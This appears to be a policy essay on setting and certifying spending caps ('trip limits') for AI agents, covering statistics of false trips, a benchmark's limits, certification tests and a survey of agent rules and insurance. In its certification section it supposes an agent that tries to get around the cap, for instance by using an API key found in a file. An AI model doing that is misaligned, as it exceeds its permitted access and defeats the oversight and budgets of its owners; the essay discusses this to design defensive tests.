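Raising the cap from $5.12 to $10.99 spares nine normal runs in every thousand, but it lets a runaway agent spend more than twice as much. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often agents run away and how much a false trip costs. Let p be the share of runs that run away and spend everything the cap allows, c the cost of a false trip, and f(B) the probability density of normal costs at a cap of B. For each extra dollar on the cap, runaway spending rises by about p dollars a run, and false trips cost about c × f(B) less. The best cap is the one at which the two are equal:

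p = c × f(B)

If a false trip wastes $2 of somebody's time and one run in a thousand runs away, the best cap is about $9.70. If one in a hundred runs away, it is about $5.20. But $2 is far too low an estimate for a false trip if stopping a run could leave a customer charged for an order that nobody recorded.

IMDA gives only one numerical threshold, as an illustration. A person might have to approve an agent's delivery route if it is twice as long as the median. In the spending example, a cap at twice the median would stop almost a quarter of normal runs. Delivery routes probably vary less, and if their σ were 0.3, the same rule would send only about ten in 1,000 for approval. A multiple of the median is therefore of little use to anyone who doesn't know the spread.

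The developer has to estimate that spread from records. Out of 1,000 runs, only about ten will cost more than the 99th percentile, so the estimate of $5.12 could easily be wrong by 60 cents in either direction. An estimate of the 99.9th percentile would depend on about one run. The developer also has to exclude faulty runs from the records. If 2 percent of the recorded runs were runaways that cost more than any normal run, the 99th percentile would be the cost of a runaway.

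### Why the right value moves

The lognormal model may be wrong about the most expensive runs, which matter most for a cap. Suppose it fits normal costs up to $5.12, but above that the share of runs that cost more than x dollars falls more slowly, in proportion to x^(−1.5). The 99.9th percentile is then about $23.80 instead of $10.99. A cap of $10.99 would stop about three normal runs in 1,000 instead of one, and the developer might need several thousand records to notice the difference.

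The cost of a normal run also changes. In November 2025 Anthropic priced Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of the previous Opus model's price. If a lower price halves the median cost to $0.25, the $5.12 cap stops only about one normal run in 1,000, but a runaway agent can make twice as many calls before reaching the cap. If people instead give the agent longer tasks and the median doubles to $1, the same cap stops about 51 normal runs in 1,000.

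Longer output from the model can have the same effect, even when the task stays the same. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 freely available models the same 24 tasks, such as booking trips, matching invoices and repairing programs. They had planned to calibrate their limits on practice runs but dropped that plan on 19 November. Two days later they raised the output limits for each reply and for the whole task, because practice runs had shown that even the highest values on their list cut off successful work. This affected models that write out their reasoning by default, as 14 of the 15 do.

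The final limits were 16,384 tokens for each reply, 98,304 tokens for each task, 48 requests to the model and 64 tool calls. The researchers' scripted solutions took 10 to 18 tool calls, so the cap on tool calls was at least three and a half times what a good solution needed. Zhu and colleagues describe the limits as fixed ceilings, not as values calibrated to be just sufficient. Generous limits are reasonable in an experiment, where a false trip would distort the comparison between models and a runaway agent wastes little except time. A business that pays for each token has more reason to set lower limits.

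The benchmark's time limits come from a measurement. The slowest model wrote 6.9 tokens a second, so generating its full allowance of 98,304 tokens would take almost four hours. After adding time to read the input and a 50% margin, the researchers set the limit at 22,440 seconds, or a little over six hours. But this calculation depends on the token limit, which they had not calibrated, so any error in the token limit carries over to the time limit.

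A program could recalculate the cap each month from the latest runs. The cap would then adjust to price changes and longer tasks, but it would also rise with a slowly growing fault. If waste made every run 10 percent more expensive each month, the cap would triple in a year without trips ever becoming unusually frequent. The program therefore also needs a fixed ceiling, which can be based on the largest bearable loss.

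### How a trip limit could be certified

A laboratory can check that a $10 cap stops an agent at $10 under difficult conditions, but not that $10 is the right amount, because that depends on the owner's tasks and finances. A certificate would therefore cover only the device, and the owner would choose the setting, much as UL tests a fuse without knowing which wire it will protect.

The laboratory would need a standard set of faults to inject, such as a tool that always returns an error, a tool whose results get longer each time, a corrupted empty value like the one in the accounting case, and a single call that starts a script with thousands of actions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) advises developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. The set should therefore include an agent that tries to get around the cap,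 for instance by sending requests with a key it found in a file.

How many tests are enough depends on the failure rate that the laboratory wants to rule out. If n independent tests all succeed, one can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about

3/n

Khan's main test of reservations had 30 successes out of 30, which is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 percent. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests. The tests also have to differ from one another, since repeating a nearly identical run mostly shows that the same run works.

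To catch overspending by agents that share a budget, the laboratory should start each test just below the cap and repeat it with, say, one, eight and 100 simultaneous calls. If a cap has passed only with a single agent, the laboratory should certify it only for single-agent use.

Let-through depends on how fast the agent is spending as well as on how the cap works. The table shows the most that an agent could spend past the cap if the program checks the total at fixed intervals and its figures are up to date at each check:

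| Rate of spending | Check every second | Check every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 a second | $0.01 | $3 |
| $0.10 a second | $0.10 | $30 |
| $1 a second | $1 | $300 |
| $14 a second, as in the accounting case | $14 | $4,200 |

The maker could publish these figures as a curve, along with the highest spending rate at which the laboratory tested the device. A buyer would then know that a spending cap checked every five minutes is adequate for one slow agent but not for a hundred fast ones.

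The laboratory can count false trips by replaying the recorded costs of normal runs and looking for calls that are refused even though enough money remains for them. Replaying 3,000 runs costs almost nothing, whereas running them again at an average of $0.82 each would cost about $2,500. Some live runs are still necessary because an agent that knows about the cap may behave differently from the recorded one.

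Missed faults are harder to count, because the laboratory first has to define harm. To check their scoring, Zhu and colleagues wrote 147 deliberately wrong solutions, each meant to fail one particular check, and confirmed that each did. A laboratory could similarly script an agent that deletes four hundred files for two cents, pays the wrong supplier or emails a customer list. A spending cap would miss all three. The laboratory can still certify the cap, but the certificate should state that it does not protect against these faults.

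The same benchmark can test how agents handle a stop or crash that leaves the result of an action uncertain. In half of its tasks, the first important change, such as a booking, returned an ambiguous reply. Each model did these tasks twice, once when the change had gone through and once when it had not. The models completed 67 of 180 tasks in the first case and 14 of 180 in the second, compared with 70 of 180 when the reply was clear. In 235 of the 310 runs that reached the ambiguous reply, the agent neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully tried again. These were fairly small models, so the best current ones may do better. But the result is a good reason to include this fault in a certification test instead of relying on the next agent to resolve what the last one left uncertain.

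A certificate should also lapse when the program changes. The benchmark's software does not start a scored run if its code differs from the version the researchers approved, and a certified cap could work the same way. This would inconvenience companies that update their agents every week, but they could keep the cap in a small separate program that rarely changes.

Bilal and colleagues propose a written contract for agents that run computer networks. The contract covers the tools and checks for each level of autonomy, and adds a budget and duties to undo changes and keep records. They point out that writing these duties down does not enforce them. They also warn against treating evidence from older systems as proof about agents. Even if a network checker works perfectly, that doesn't show that an agent's changes will go through it.

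### Who is writing the rules

In the United States, work on standards for AI agents is at an early stage. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, aims to produce voluntary guidelines that will inform industry-led standards. It also supports research on how agents prove their identity and what they have permission to do, but it does not set limits or tests for agents.

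A second NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, could eventually have more force. It adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies have to use, to particular kinds of AI. The title says "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 tells agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". As of 20 October, the versions for single agents and for teams of agents were still only proposals, but the project had released an outline for AI that makes predictions.

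The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is closer to a rule for trip limits. It is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents with little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that use them. It recommends a policy that sets automatic responses to defined situations, a quick way to block or terminate an agent, and drills. People and AI systems should attack the controls before anyone relies on them. After an incident, the organisation should check and strengthen its containment before the agents resume, which is similar to finding out why a fuse blew before replacing it.

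Singapore's framework covers more of what an ordinary business needs to decide. IMDA recommends limiting an agent's tools, its freedom to plan and what it can affect, and having procedures for taking it offline. A company might set an alert for too many repeated tool calls within a certain time. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, whereas a serious one may halt the agent until a person has looked at it. IMDA also recommends testing agents many times, both alone and together, in conditions close to real use. The company still decides how many repeated calls are too many and how much risk to accept once the limits are in place.

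*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the ministry MDDI, presents the framework as guidance. In July, MAS, the country's financial regulator, proposed a further framework for agents in finance. It covers what an agent may do, how a program assesses each action before it happens, and what records the firm keeps. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that this proposal is not regulatory guidance and does not indicate what MAS will expect of firms later.

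OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes lists of common risks that many developers use as checklists. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models recommends rate limits and timeouts to address "unbounded consumption", and narrower permissions to address "excessive agency". In December 2025 it published a separate list for agents, which includes misuse of tools and failures that spread from one agent to another. These lists help developers notice a missing limit but give little help in choosing its value.

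The European Union's AI Act has the clearest legal requirement to make a system stoppable. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". Unlike a trip limit, the button needs a person to press it, so it does not help if an agent spends $50,000 while its overseer is away. The "safe state" wording is still useful, because a system that stops halfway through moving customers' accounts would arguably not comply. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so most programming agents fall outside the rule. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027.

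AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents released in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for them. It is the closest parallel to the old link between fire insurance and equipment testing. To be certified, a company needs an outside audit and technical tests at least every three months, and such frequent testing suits products that change quickly. The tests check, among other things, whether the company's agent makes tool calls that it should not, but the company still chooses its own caps.

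Many other insurers have instead moved toward excluding losses from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an insurance group, drafted an even wider exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. An insurer that excludes a loss has little reason to inspect the controls that might prevent it. The fire insurers of the 1880s had more reason to do so, because they were already paying for fires when they wrote their wiring rules.

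Spending caps alone would do little to bring these insurers back. With one runaway in 1,000 runs and a cap of $10.99, the expected loss is about a cent a run, which few companies need to insure. Companies are more likely to want cover for leaked medical records or a deleted database. An insurer offering that cover would care most about scope limits and backups, and would need evidence of how often these fail.

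| Source of the rule | Is it binding? | What it provides for limits |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA | No | Principles, and advice to test |
| NIST, control overlays for agents | Not yet written | Nothing yet |
| IMDA | No | Principles, kinds of test and one illustrative number |
| MAS proposal for finance | No | A framework for checks before each action |
| OWASP lists | No | Principles |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems once it applies | A principle |
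| AIUC-1 | Only if a company or its customer adopts it | Regular tests |
| Insurers' AI exclusions | Yes, for policies that contain them | Nothing |

None of them gives a general value for a cap, and perhaps none should, since agents' tasks differ so much. A standard way of measuring let-through would be more useful and would not require agreement on a number. The 1897 code standardized a measurement in a similar way, by having testers wait about five minutes to find a fuse's melting current.

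### Lessons from early electricity regulation

Using the early history of electricity to guide AI policy requires some caution, because electricity is only one technology, it is easy to pick the episodes that seem to fit, and popular accounts of the period contain errors.

A serious accident can lead a government to enforce a rule it already has, as well as to write new ones. A New York state law of 1884 required companies to put their wires underground, but they largely ignored it. In October 1889 John Feeks, a lineman, died on overhead wires in front of a lunchtime crowd, and within months the city was cutting wires down. Voluntary guidance on agents could likewise quickly become compulsory after a serious accident, so it is worth getting the details right before then.

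Accidents also give companies a chance to promote rules that suit them. After the deaths in New York, Edison, who sold direct current, wrote that he wanted to "prohibit entirely the use of alternating currents", which his competitors sold. He also argued against burying the wires. His claim about the danger had some basis, since Dalziel later found that people could let go of a wire at a much higher direct current than alternating current. But high-voltage wires of either kind could kill, so a ban would have been a poor substitute for moving them out of reach. Companies that sell gateways, audits or insurance for agents would also benefit from rules that require their products. Their evidence may be good, but somebody else should repeat the tests.

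Engineers who took part early had a lasting influence on electrical rules, partly because there were few other experts. The same is probably true of agents now, which is a reason to take part in the work at NIST and elsewhere before the main choices are settled. It is also a reason to include people who would bear the losses, such as customers whose records an agent can delete, because developers will notice false trips sooner than harm to somebody else.

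People also accept a hard limit on the electricity they use every day. An average American home draws about 5 amperes at 240 volts, and a 100-ampere main breaker allows twenty times that, so most households rarely notice it. The $10.99 cap is similarly high, at 22 times the median cost of a run. Users may accept caps on agents just as willingly if ordinary work seldom reaches them.
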